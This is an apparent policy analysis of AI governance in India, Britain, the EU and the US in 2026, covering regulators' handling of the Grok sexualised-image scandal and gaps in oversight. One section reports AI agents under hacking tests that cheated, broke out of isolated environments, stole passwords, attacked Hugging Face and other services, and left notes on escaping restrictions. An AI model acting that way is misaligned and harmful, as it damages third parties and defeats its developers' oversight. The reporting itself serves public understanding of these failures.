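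The absence of regulators matters more. According to an official statement quoted in PTI's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*, the group is the "apex inter-ministerial body" and will coordinate policy across ministries, departments and sectoral regulators. Yet neither the central bank nor SEBI, the securities regulator, has a seat, although both had already done detailed work on AI. The secretary for economic affairs, who has traditionally sat on the central bank's board, could carry messages but does not run the bank. The home ministry, which oversees the police response to AI-enabled crime, is also missing, though the National Security Council's secretariat may represent some of its concerns.

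The group's obvious weakness is that it cannot bind anyone. MeitY created it with an office memorandum, an internal government document that cites no statute and that only the IT minister approved. The financial regulators get their powers from acts of Parliament, and other ministries get their responsibilities from rules under the constitution. Under those rules, disagreements between departments on a shared subject go to the Cabinet. Unlike Britain's new Cabinet committee on AI, India's group cannot settle such disputes itself. If the industry department rejected its advice on copyright, the group could do little except take the matter higher.

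Defenders of having a minister as chair could answer that Indian ministries settle most shared business by consultation anyway, and that a minister can raise a dispute in Cabinet more easily than a scientific adviser could. Sood would have been a fairly neutral chair with little power. Vaishnaw has power, but his ministry, MeitY, promotes AI, writes the rules for platforms and has its own position in the disputes the group is supposed to settle. Three of the group's ten members, including the chair and vice-chair, come from MeitY.

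Under MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026), the ministry's secretary, a post held by Krishnan, chairs the expert committee. The other members are Ravindran, representatives of three bodies linked to the technology industry, and the director of IIT Gandhinagar. Ravindran's committee had suggested including experts in law, public administration and national security. News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) describes the committee's role as purely advisory. Krishnan is also the convener of the group it advises, so the secretary of one ministry is involved in both giving and receiving the advice.

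There seems to be no public record of the group's meetings, so it is unclear whether or how often it has met. It also does not appear to have issued any guideline or decision by early December 2026. Ravindran's committee proposed that its first tasks include a risk framework designed for India, a review of gaps in the law and a single circular listing the rules that already apply to AI. Completing any of these would be good evidence that the group was working.

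### The India AI Safety Institute

Vaishnaw announced the Institute in January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" model, in which universities, research centres and companies join a central hub and take up projects. The hub belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, MeitY's programme for expanding the country's computing power, data and models. The Institute has no statute and apparently no chair of its own, and the Mission's chief executive is the senior official above it. New Kerala's *Saurabh Vijay Takes Charge as CEO of IndiaAI Mission, Driving AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that Saurabh Vijay, the head of the agency that issues India's national identity numbers, became chief executive in June.

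Ravindran and colleagues proposed that the Institute test AI systems, draft standards, train officials, represent India in the international network of similar bodies, brief the coordinating group and explain to companies how existing laws apply to AI. The last job would be awkward for a technical body inside MeitY, because the central bank and SEBI interpret their own rules and need not accept the Institute's interpretation.

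The Institute has so far concentrated on tools, such as methods for reducing bias, protecting privacy and making a model forget data. These are sensible priorities for a country where most people will use AI through public services in many languages. But the Institute does not seem to have tested frontier models before release, as the British and American bodies have. Its network gives it access to researchers whom a ministry could not easily hire, though its projects are spread among institutions that have other work to do.

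### A law after all

The policy of avoiding a new law began to weaken within six months. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that, in late April 2026, officials expected the new group to push for a single legal framework for every company offering AI in India, including the developers of language models. One official said that AI raised problems that the rules for internet companies do not address.

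The proposal came from the minister, Vaishnaw, and his ministry. On October 8 he said he would ask his department for a consultation paper on regulation, with safety as its most important subject, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He added that legislation alone could not govern AI and that the industry would have to take primary responsibility for the risks. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) described the paper as the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework, which would build legal requirements into the software. On October 23 Vaishnaw went further, saying that the risks of AI now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*.

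The consultation paper had not appeared by December 6, about a month after it was due. MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Until Parliament passes a law, the regulators keep their separate powers, and India still has no authority of the kind TRAI proposed in 2023.

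## How did the four governments respond to the same failure?

In late December 2025 Elon Musk's social network X added a feature that let users edit pictures with Grok, the chatbot made by his AI company xAI. Users soon found that Grok would turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised images, and they made huge numbers of these, mostly of women and girls. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 that showed children, and internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

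Many laws treat making an image and spreading it as separate acts, but the feature combined them. xAI's model made the image and X then spread it. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how a stranger could take a photo from someone's post, alter it and circulate the result on the same platform. Some regulators had power over the making of the images and others only over their spread, and this division shaped most of what followed.

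| Government | Body | First formal step | Law | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | MeitY | January 2: notice to X | Information Technology Act and its rules | X removed content and deleted accounts by January 11; no known penalty |
| Britain | Ofcom | January 12: investigation of X | Online Safety Act | Open; Ofcom narrowed it in October |
| Britain | ICO | February 3: investigations of X's Irish company and xAI | Data protection law | No announced result |
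| EU | European Commission | January 26: proceedings against X | Digital Services Act | Undecided |
| EU | Irish Data Protection Commission | February 16: notice of an inquiry to X's Irish company | Data protection law | No announced result |
| United States | California attorney general | January 14: investigation of xAI | State laws on child abuse material, public decency and deepfakes | xAI had made some changes by January 16; no announced result |
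| United States | Virginia and Oregon attorneys general | November 23: lawsuits | State consumer protection law | Unresolved |
| United States | FTC | None known | None used | No known case over the images |

### India's 72-hour deadline

MeitY acted first. LiveLaw's *Union Govt Writes To X Corp Over Alleged Misuse Of 'Grok' AI* (2026) describes a notice in which the ministry told X to remove the unlawful images, act against the accounts responsible, review how Grok handled prompts and pictures, and report back within 72 hours. If X did not comply, it could lose its protection from liability for what users post, and X and its officers might face prosecution under several criminal laws listed in the notice.

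X asked for more time and got until January 7, according to LexisNexis' *Grok obscene AI content* (2026). It sent a long reply about its policies and its respect for Indian law. PTI's *Reply not adequate* reported that officials found this inadequate and asked for details of specific action and steps to prevent a repeat. By January 11, X had blocked about 3,500 items, deleted 600 accounts and admitted a mistake, according to government sources in Storyboard18's *After MeitY notice, X takes down obscene Grok content, deletes 600 accounts* (2026).

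Those sources were describing their own government's success. Their figures also count content and accounts that X removed, which is weak evidence of how much Grok itself had changed, although X promised better safeguards. The ministry's legal threat was stronger against X as a host than against Grok as the maker of the images, since Grok probably never had a host's legal protection to lose. X gave in without testing the point in court.

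India had no second investigation. MeitY sent copies of its notice to the home ministry and to the national commissions for women and for children's rights. The home ministry's involvement could have mattered most, because prosecuting the offences on MeitY's list is a job for the police. There seems to be no public record that any of the three opened a separate case or received X's reply.

### The chatbot that Ofcom could not investigate

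Ofcom contacted X on January 5, gave it until January 9 to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on January 12. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the main issue was whether X had properly assessed the risk of illegal images, tried to keep users from seeing them and removed them quickly once it knew about them. Ofcom also looked at whether children could reach pornography on X. X soon said that it had stopped people from using the Grok account to make intimate images of others. Ofcom welcomed this but continued the investigation.

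In an update on February 3, Ofcom (2026) explained what it could not investigate. The Online Safety Act covers search services, services that publish pornography and services where users see each other's content. It doesn't cover a chatbot if people can talk only to the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases for its answers, and it can't produce pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, much of what the chatbot generates falls outside it. The Act generally covers an image made without an internet search only if the image is pornographic or users can share it with other users of the chatbot.

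If someone asks Grok on X to alter a photograph of a neighbour and the result appears in a public thread, Ofcom can examine how X dealt with the risk. If the same person makes the same image in the stand-alone Grok service and does not share it, Ofcom cannot investigate its creation, even if the image is illegal. The service must check users' ages if the image is pornographic, but this only keeps children from seeing it and does not protect the neighbour. Ofcom therefore opened no case against xAI over the images and considered one only over age checks.

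The ICO covered part of this gap. It had written to X and xAI on January 7. On the day of Ofcom's update, ICO (2026) announced investigations of both X's Irish company and X.AI LLC, the American company behind Grok. The ICO's authority covers the use of personal data, so it applies whether or not anyone shared the resulting image. The ICO could also examine how xAI developed Grok, including whether it built in suitable safeguards. The law firm Macfarlanes considered the ICO's route arguably more straightforward because the legal questions were familiar.

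The second investigation therefore covered a company and a stage of the process that the first could not reach, but part of the gap remained. Data protection law protects identifiable people, so it does little about a sexual image of an invented child, although possessing such an image is a crime in Britain.

Ofcom said it was in close contact with the ICO, and the two regulators already had agreements on working together. Neither has said whether they exchanged evidence. The most useful evidence would probably be X's answers to Ofcom's formal requests, which by law must be accurate and complete.

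### Closing the gap in stages

British law already prohibited sharing an intimate image without the person's consent, including one made with AI. On February 6, creating or requesting such an image also became a crime. The government made this a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, according to Wiggin's *Grok controversy*, so regulated services have to take steps to prevent it. The change gave Ofcom more to enforce against platforms like X but brought no new chatbots under the Act. For an image that never leaves a stand-alone chatbot, the new offence mainly helps the police, who can pursue the person who asked for it.

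The government also planned to ban "nudification" tools, which make people in photographs appear undressed. Burton, in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X*, asks whether the ban would cover multi-purpose systems such as Grok. A ban on products made only for this purpose would not cover Grok, the product that caused the scandal.

The most direct fix would be to regulate chatbots themselves. The science secretary told MPs on December 3, 2025 that the government would look at how to do this, so ministers knew some weeks before the Grok images appeared that the law might need changing. After the scandal, Macfarlanes described Westminster as moving to close the loophole. Ofcom cannot extend its own powers and said that any change was a matter for ministers and Parliament.

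Ofcom meanwhile pressed the platforms it does regulate. In September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. On October 14 it narrowed its investigation of X by setting aside its assessment of X's duties towards children, without making findings, so that the rest of the case could move faster. Ofcom had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography on X, but this flaw was not directly related to the Grok reports, and X had fixed it. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional decision. Reuters had found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

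### Brussels and Dublin

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. On January 26 the Commission opened proceedings under this law to examine whether X had done so before adding Grok. It also extended a 2023 investigation into the software that chooses which posts people see, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Paypers reports that the Commission has the support of the Irish media regulator, which coordinates the law's enforcement in Ireland, where X has its European base.

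Some evidence suggests that X had not done the assessment. Vergnolle examined the three annual risk reports that X has produced under the law and found that none mentioned Grok. One report rated the spread of child abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If the Commission agrees, platforms will have to cover any chatbot they build into their service in their risk reports.

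The Commission had still not decided the case by December 3. Vergnolle sees it as a test of the whole law, because nobody seriously disputes that child abuse images are illegal, and disinformation or addictive design would be much harder to punish. That is only partly right, because the Commission has to prove that X managed the risk badly, which is harder than proving that the images were illegal. X can argue about what a reasonable company would have done. US officials have also pressed Europe to reduce its enforcement of the law, though there is no direct evidence that this delayed the Grok case.

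Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which polices X's use of personal data because X's European company is in Dublin, told the company on February 16 that it was conducting its own inquiry. The inquiry concerns images that Grok's functions appear to have created on X from the data of people in Europe, including children (Data Protection Commission, 2026). It adds a different legal ground, since X could have misused people's photographs even if it assessed its risks well, or assessed its risks badly without misusing photographs. The inquiry covers only X's Irish company and Grok as part of X, whereas the British ICO also named xAI.

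Sixty-one data protection authorities, including those of Ireland and Britain, issued a joint statement, according to RPC's *ICO opens formal investigations into X's data processing regarding Grok AI* (2026). The statement shows that they agreed on a position, but not that they shared files. The Commission and the Irish authority have not said publicly whether they exchanged evidence.

For stand-alone tools, the EU relied on the AI Act's new ban on systems that produce such images. The Act's own authorities enforce the ban, which took effect almost a year after the scandal. Vergnolle doubts that adding provisions is better than enforcing existing ones vigorously. This criticism applies to X, which already had duties under the Digital Services Act, but it applies less well to a chatbot outside any large platform, because that law might not cover it.

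### American states without the FTC

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of xAI on January 14. Two days later he ordered the company to stop creating and distributing the images and gave it five days to respond, according to ConsumerAffairs' *California orders xAI's Grok to halt alleged deepfake abuse*. One of the laws he cited, on deepfake pornography, had been in force for only two weeks, CalMatters (2026) reported. Bonta's order covered xAI's creation of the images, which Ofcom could not investigate.

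The FTC does not seem to have brought a case over the images, although it could have examined whether xAI misled people about Grok's safety. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 also requires the agency to ensure that platforms remove intimate images when victims ask, but platforms did not have to comply until May 2026.

A 2022 consent order already gave the FTC some control over X's use of personal data. X asked the FTC to end the order, complaining that it hindered AI work, and on June 3 the FTC invited public comments on the request, according to Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026). Inviting comments does not show that the FTC agrees, but its only known proceeding on X that year concerned whether to loosen its control, while other governments were investigating the company.

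Virginia and Oregon, whose attorneys general are both Democrats (Rankin 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*), sued Musk's companies on November 23. The states say that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards, and Oregon also argues that offering Grok with such weak safeguards was itself unlawful. Virginia alleges that the companies saw a chance to profit from the sexualized images (Dupré 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). X answered the lawsuits with a long public statement about protecting children.

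These lawsuits add to California's investigation by addressing what the companies told the public and how they designed the product, which would matter even if a court blamed users for individual images. They can't easily replace a federal case, because a state's consumer law mainly protects its own residents and each attorney general could seek a different remedy. Virginia and Oregon probably coordinated, since they filed on the same day, but nothing public shows whether California shared evidence with them.

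### Why were India and California faster?

The number of agencies does not explain how quickly each government responded. India had one active agency and finished within ten days of its notice. The EU also had one body, the Commission, in charge of its platform case, but the Commission opened that case two weeks after Ofcom opened its own. In Britain and the EU, the second investigator started weeks after the first, and there is no sign that the first had waited for it. Divided authority helped California, which could act without the FTC.

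The strength of the law also explains little about how the governments responded. Ofcom and the Commission can both impose very large fines, but neither had reached a decision when it last reported publicly on the case. MeitY relied on a law that is poorly suited to chatbots.

India and California each sent a letter with a short deadline, a step that requires only reasonable grounds for concern. Ofcom takes longer to impose a fine because it has to collect evidence, publish a provisional view, let the company answer in full and then make a decision that can survive in court. MeitY did not have to do any of this, and it published no finding that X or the public could examine. In 2024 it withdrew its own advisory on AI models after two weeks, which shows that fast action by a ministry can also be careless.

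Ofcom's emergency powers are slow. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026), who directs Ofcom's online safety work, explained that a temporary court order against a site requires about as much evidence as a permanent one. Griffiths suggested a new power to make a service act at once when there is an urgent risk of serious harm. Such a power would not guarantee a quick result. The Digital Services Act already allows the Commission to order interim measures, but X had announced changes to Grok before the Commission opened its case, which made it harder to argue that the matter was urgent.

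### One company, several legal addresses

X's legal position differed in each place, which limits the comparison. X Internet Unlimited Company in Dublin provides X in Britain and the EU, so an Irish authority took the data protection case for the whole EU. The British regulators had to deal with an Irish company and an American one. Griffiths told the Lords that collecting fines from foreign sites with no British assets is particularly difficult, though this is probably a bigger problem with small pornography sites than with X.

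India could pursue an individual because its rules require large platforms to appoint a chief compliance officer. MeitY addressed its notice to the officer at X, according to News On AIR's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issues notice to X* (2026). Threatening officers with prosecution may make a company act faster than a possible fine two years later. California had an advantage because xAI was based there. By the time Virginia and Oregon sued, SpaceX owned xAI, so they were suing a different and much larger company.

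MeitY and Ofcom acted before X announced its main changes to Grok, while California's letter, the Commission's proceedings and both data protection investigations came afterwards, so the governments were not all responding to the same product. At least one change also depended on local law, with xAI blocking certain images of people in places where generating them was illegal. X was answering several governments at once in the first half of January, and the public record does not show which of them persuaded it to change Grok.

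## What did no agency cover?

During the Grok scandal, Ofcom had no power over images that stayed inside a stand-alone chatbot, because of how Parliament had worded a statute. But a gap can also exist where several agencies have enough power to act and none does. The American law professor William Buzbee explained in 2003 how this happens and called the result a "regulatory commons", after the shared pasture that every farmer overgrazes because the others bear most of the harm.

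In Buzbee's version, agencies can each act sensibly and still neglect a problem that doesn't match any single agency's jurisdiction, such as urban sprawl. An agency that took on the problem would have to commit staff, face political trouble, and share the credit with others that could claim part of the subject. An agency that leaves it alone can expect somebody else to act. If nobody does, it takes little of the blame, because the public doesn't know whom to ask.

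This explanation applies only where agencies already have the power to act. If none does, the gap comes from a missing law, and if one does but has too few people, it comes from a lack of staff. The remedies also differ in speed, since a president or prime minister can often name a lead agency quickly, while a statute may take years.

### Biological misuse and loss of control

Executive Order 14409 defines a "covered" model by its hacking ability. This definition leaves out two serious dangers, that a model might help somebody make a pathogen or that it might act against its developer's wishes. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, which included giving models human values, towards protecting against threats such as cyberattacks.

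Several agencies have some of the means to deal with biological misuse. The Commerce Department's testing centre has agreements with the main developers, and *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) describes its work as largely about national security risks such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Energy Department has the weapons laboratories. But no published order gives any agency the job of deciding which models need special review for biological risks, as the NSA director does for hacking. Somebody may be doing this work in secret, but outsiders have had no way to tell since the centre stopped publishing its results.

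This is the gap in Washington that comes closest to Buzbee's description. An executive order gave the NSA its role in hacking, and the president could name a lead agency for biology the same way, using experts the government already employs. Without a new law, though, that agency could only ask developers to cooperate. There is no direct evidence that any agency held back because it expected another to act. A simpler explanation is that Mythos frightened officials and bankers about hacking, so they wrote an order about hacking. Either way, divided authority is the main reason that nobody is clearly in charge.

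Loss of control is a harder case. The hacking benchmark measures whether a model can break into something when a tester tells it to, but an escape also depends on whether the model will do so without being told. Trump's June memorandum on national security calls for controllable AI only in systems that defence and intelligence agencies adopt. It also directs the NSA and other agencies to help developers secure their models and data centres, but that work mainly protects models from intruders rather than protecting other people's computers from the models. No agency seems to be responsible for making developers contain their models, and no federal statute clearly provides the power to do so.

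Even on hacking, the order could miss a model it should cover. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert is positioned to catch a mistake. It proposes that independent research centres that already work for the Department of War, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models first, while the agencies still make the final decision.

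### The agents that escaped

The danger that the order had left out became real in July 2026. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes the incident. OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of two models, one of them unreleased, in an isolated environment without internet access. The models tried to cheat. They found previously unknown software flaws and used them to move through OpenAI's network to a computer with an internet connection. They worked out that Hugging Face, a public store of AI models and data, probably held the answers, and broke into it with stolen passwords and more unknown flaws.

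The models were active on the internet for four days and used exposed logins to enter at least four other services, according to *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*, from Rep. Lieu's office. OpenAI apparently did not know that its models were responsible until about a week later, when Hugging Face publicly described the attack.

Anthropic and Meta later reported similar incidents. In early August the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI disclosed further escapes on the same day (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). One agent had faked identities to plant malware, and another had broken into a real website. The British cases occurred during the government's own tests, when agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).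 Official testing therefore carries some of the risk it is meant to measure. In September OpenAI said that its models might also have gone after government websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*).

Hugging Face, the victim, reported the July break-in to law enforcement. No other report of the attack to an American agency seems to be public. The European Commission says OpenAI and Anthropic told it about their incidents before publishing them. The EU AI Office later demanded more information. The UK AI Security Institute learned of some escapes firsthand, but it could only study them and warn ministers.

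In Washington, most of the visible response came from Congress. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, from the law firm Spencer Fane, quotes an August 3 letter in which senators from both parties said the federal government could not be "passive". House Democrats sent OpenAI and Anthropic letters with a total of 51 signatures, asking how the agents had got out and who was watching, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reports that lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". No federal agency appears to have announced a penalty or a formal order against any of the companies over the escapes.

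CAISI, the office with the most relevant skills, was in a weak position. Gold wrote in *'It feels like early COVID'*, a CNN report from August, that the White House had kept CAISI out of meetings between agencies and stopped its public reports. Gold found little consensus in the White House about who was ultimately responsible for AI oversight. Administration officials defended the involvement of several departments as the right approach to a technology that affects many industries.

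That disagreement probably slowed the response, but unclear law was the larger obstacle. Lieu's office argues that a human who had done what OpenAI's models did would have committed a felony. But the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally get into computers without permission, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes lawmakers and lawyers debating whether to rely on that act, on the FTC or on new legislation. The June order told the Justice Department to prioritise computer crime committed with AI, an instruction that is easier to apply to a criminal who uses a model than to a developer that loses control of one.

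A private lawsuit may test the law before any agency does. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that a legal group and a law firm have brought a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer fraud statute, arguing that the models' autonomy is no defence.

The idea of a regulatory commons explains less here than it does for biology, because an agency cannot decline to use a power that it doesn't clearly have. The FTC may be an exception. Its authority over unfair business practices is broad enough that it could at least have asked whether a company's careless testing had harmed others, but there is no public sign that it did.

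Two bills in Congress would address different parts of the problem. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, before the escape, would require companies to disclose significant risks and incidents. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced in September, would have NIST write standards for organisations that use AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Those standards could make agents safer for the businesses that use them, but an escape from a developer's own laboratory would fall mainly under the reporting bill.

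Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, wants the government to have the power to investigate serious incidents as well as receive reports of them. A company's reports are only as good as its monitoring, and OpenAI's monitoring failed in July.

### A promise without a monitor

On September 29 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Trump. Each company promised to adopt strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them and set up a board committee to review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Duball adds that the controls should monitor models' abilities and alignment (how far they act as people intend) and give the responsible staff enough authority to stop models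 from hacking.

The audit reports therefore go to the company's own directors. No step that the press described would send the reports to a government agency, so an official would have to ask whether a company had kept its promise.

Trump said that he would name somebody to oversee the accord, that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and that the accord was "morally binding". He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Competitors have a motive to expose one another's failures, but they can't see one another's audits.

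When asked about misuse, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, and Duball noticed that he left out the FTC. The FTC has the most obvious legal route to enforcing a voluntary promise. If a company publicly claims that an outside auditor checks its models and no auditor does, the FTC can treat the claim as deceptive. A breach of a vague promise would be harder to prove, since almost any company could say that its controls were strong.

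The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced five days later, has the job of coordinating federal work on AI, not auditing companies. In November, the administration still had not said how it would monitor the accord, according to ABC News. In a statement, it pointed to the task force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had requested from his council of science advisers.

Divided authority does not explain this gap well, because the president negotiated the accord himself and could have named a monitor then. But without a statute, any monitor would have been unable to make a company hand over an audit. CAISSI, the natural candidate, also had no permanent director and, when Gold reported on it, only about thirty staff.

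Supporters can reply that the accord was a first step. Its text says that turning the commitments into law over time may make sense, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". The companies were also already taking some of the measures in some form, so failing to monitor the accord may matter less than the ceremony suggested. But an accord that mostly repeats existing practice adds little protection.

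### Models that only the developer uses

Developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them to the public, including to build the next model. CNAS estimates that in early 2026 internal models were about two months ahead of public ones. Government reviews have mostly concentrated on release, so a model can do consequential work for weeks before any official examines it. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal model that had not yet been released.

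| Government | What it can see before release | Can it insist? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Models that developers submit when nearly ready to launch, and whatever they share with CAISSI | No |
| Britain | Whatever developers show the UK AI Security Institute | No |
| European Union | Documents and access that the EU AI Office demands from developers | Yes for models on the EU market; disputed for models still in testing |
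| India | Whatever companies choose to share; no known testing before release | No clear power |

California is a partial exception. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to send a state office summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. No federal agency has a right to similar information.

Some evidence suggests that outsiders don't learn of many incidents. CNAS cites an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while". It also cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's restrictions. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI, argues that companies feel more pressure to disclose incidents that harm others than incidents that stay on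 their own networks. If he is right, the public cases are a biased sample, and nobody outside the companies can say how biased.

The Congressional Research Service warns that a large federal collection of sensitive information about models could attract attackers, and companies have their own reasons to keep a misbehaving model off their networks. These are good reasons to limit what companies must report about internal models and to protect it carefully. They are weaker reasons to require no reporting, since in July the company's interest in its own security did not protect Hugging Face.

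Missing law is the main cause of the gaps in all four places. CNAS proposes that the White House extend the June order to powerful internal models. This would need no statute, but submission would still be voluntary. The EU has the strongest powers and a single supervisor for models. Its remaining weakness is that its law applies when a developer puts a model on the market.

### Agencies without the people

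CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, has a clear job but too few people to do it. It has a part in five of the nine tasks that the Congressional Research Service lists from the June order, including three that were due within thirty days. By then CISA had lost a third of its staff, and the administration had forced out nearly all the agency's senior career officials and was proposing to cut another $700 million from its budget, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

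The order assigns the hacking benchmark to three bodies, so in principle the other two could make up for CISA's losses. The Brennan Center doubts it. The NSA kept most of its budget but lost leaders in a purge in 2025, and the Treasury knows about threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead on AI across the government. Neither has CISA's links to civilian agencies and local utilities. Here the overlap probably made the shortage harder to see, because every task was still assigned to several agencies.

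One proposal from August would make AI a "critical infrastructure" sector, like energy or water, with CISA as its lead agency (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). That would solve Buzbee's problem, since everybody would know whom to ask. But without more staff, CISA could not meet the responsibility it had clearly been given.

The shortage at CAISSI is cheaper to fix. CNAS cites three think tanks, including itself, that recommend annual budgets for the centre of $59 million to $100 million, compared with its regular $10 million. Money may not be enough, because the government has to compete for staff with the companies it would be checking. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of people with new doctorates in AI go straight into the private sector.

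### Would a single agency have left the same gaps?

Defenders of the present arrangement can argue that a single AI agency would have missed the same things. If the US government merged CAISI, CISA, the NSA's AI work and the FTC's technology staff without changing their powers or budgets, the new agency still could not demand to see an internal model or require a company to report a model's escape. It would be as unsure as the Justice Department about who is liable when an agent hacks a website, and it would have no additional cybersecurity staff. A merger would probably close the gap on biological misuse, because the director could not wait for another agency to act.

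Experience abroad supports most of this argument. Britain has one recognised body for testing frontier models, but no law gives it a right to see them. Many EU governments were late in appointing national authorities, but this had little effect on the response to the escapes because the Commission alone enforces the rules on models. A statute gave the Commission the power to demand answers.

The argument is weaker if a single agency would have been better at getting the missing law passed. The Next Web blames White House infighting for the lack of new federal rules after Mythos, and an agency with sole responsibility might have gone to Congress with a clear list of what it needed. The UK AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham had some of this effect, but it helped produce principles and a Cabinet committee, but no bill.

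In Washington the larger obstacles seem to have been political. Trump dropped an earlier version of the June order, which had a 90-day review period, over concerns that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs a political committee that supports AI safety, told Gold that six months earlier "nobody" in Congress had treated AI regulation as an immediate priority, though he expected major legislation within eight months. In September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, still described agreement as "elusive". A single agency would have faced the same president and Congress. It would also have needed their support to exist, because only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test and license models, as the Brennan Center points out.

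## Did agencies make contradictory demands?

Companies also complain about several agencies acting on them at once. Two demands contradict each other only if obeying one means breaking the other. A ban from one agency and permission from another do not contradict each other, because the company can comply with both by obeying the ban. Few disputes over AI come close to a contradiction. In most, parts of a government acted on opposite views of the same company but left it a way to obey every order, so they are better described as mixed signals. In others, the demands were compatible, but meeting them all took time and money.

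### A supplier the Pentagon could not trust

Until late 2025 the Department of War was satisfied with Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

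That autumn the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted a contract that allowed Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

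Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24, 2026 that its concerns were "understandable", but that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and everyone affiliated with it. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The two threats contradicted each other, because the first presumed that the company was too dangerous to buy from and the second that the government could not do without it.

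Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump used his social network to order every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. He gave departments such as War six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X. He barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, effective immediately, and in the same post required Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months.

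That post came closest to an impossible demand in the affair. The department got Claude through other companies' platforms, so a contractor running one of them could not both drop all business with Anthropic at once and keep Claude working through the transition. But both instructions came from the same department, so giving one agency sole authority would not have prevented the conflict. A week later the department's chief information officer allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which in practice favoured the transition over an immediate break.

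### The NSA's use of Mythos

Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model on April 7 and limited access to about forty organisations. Later that month Axios reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA was using it, although the NSA belongs to the Department of War. One source said other parts of the department were using it too. Axios did not establish what the NSA used the model for, but most organisations with access were using it to search their own systems for security flaws.

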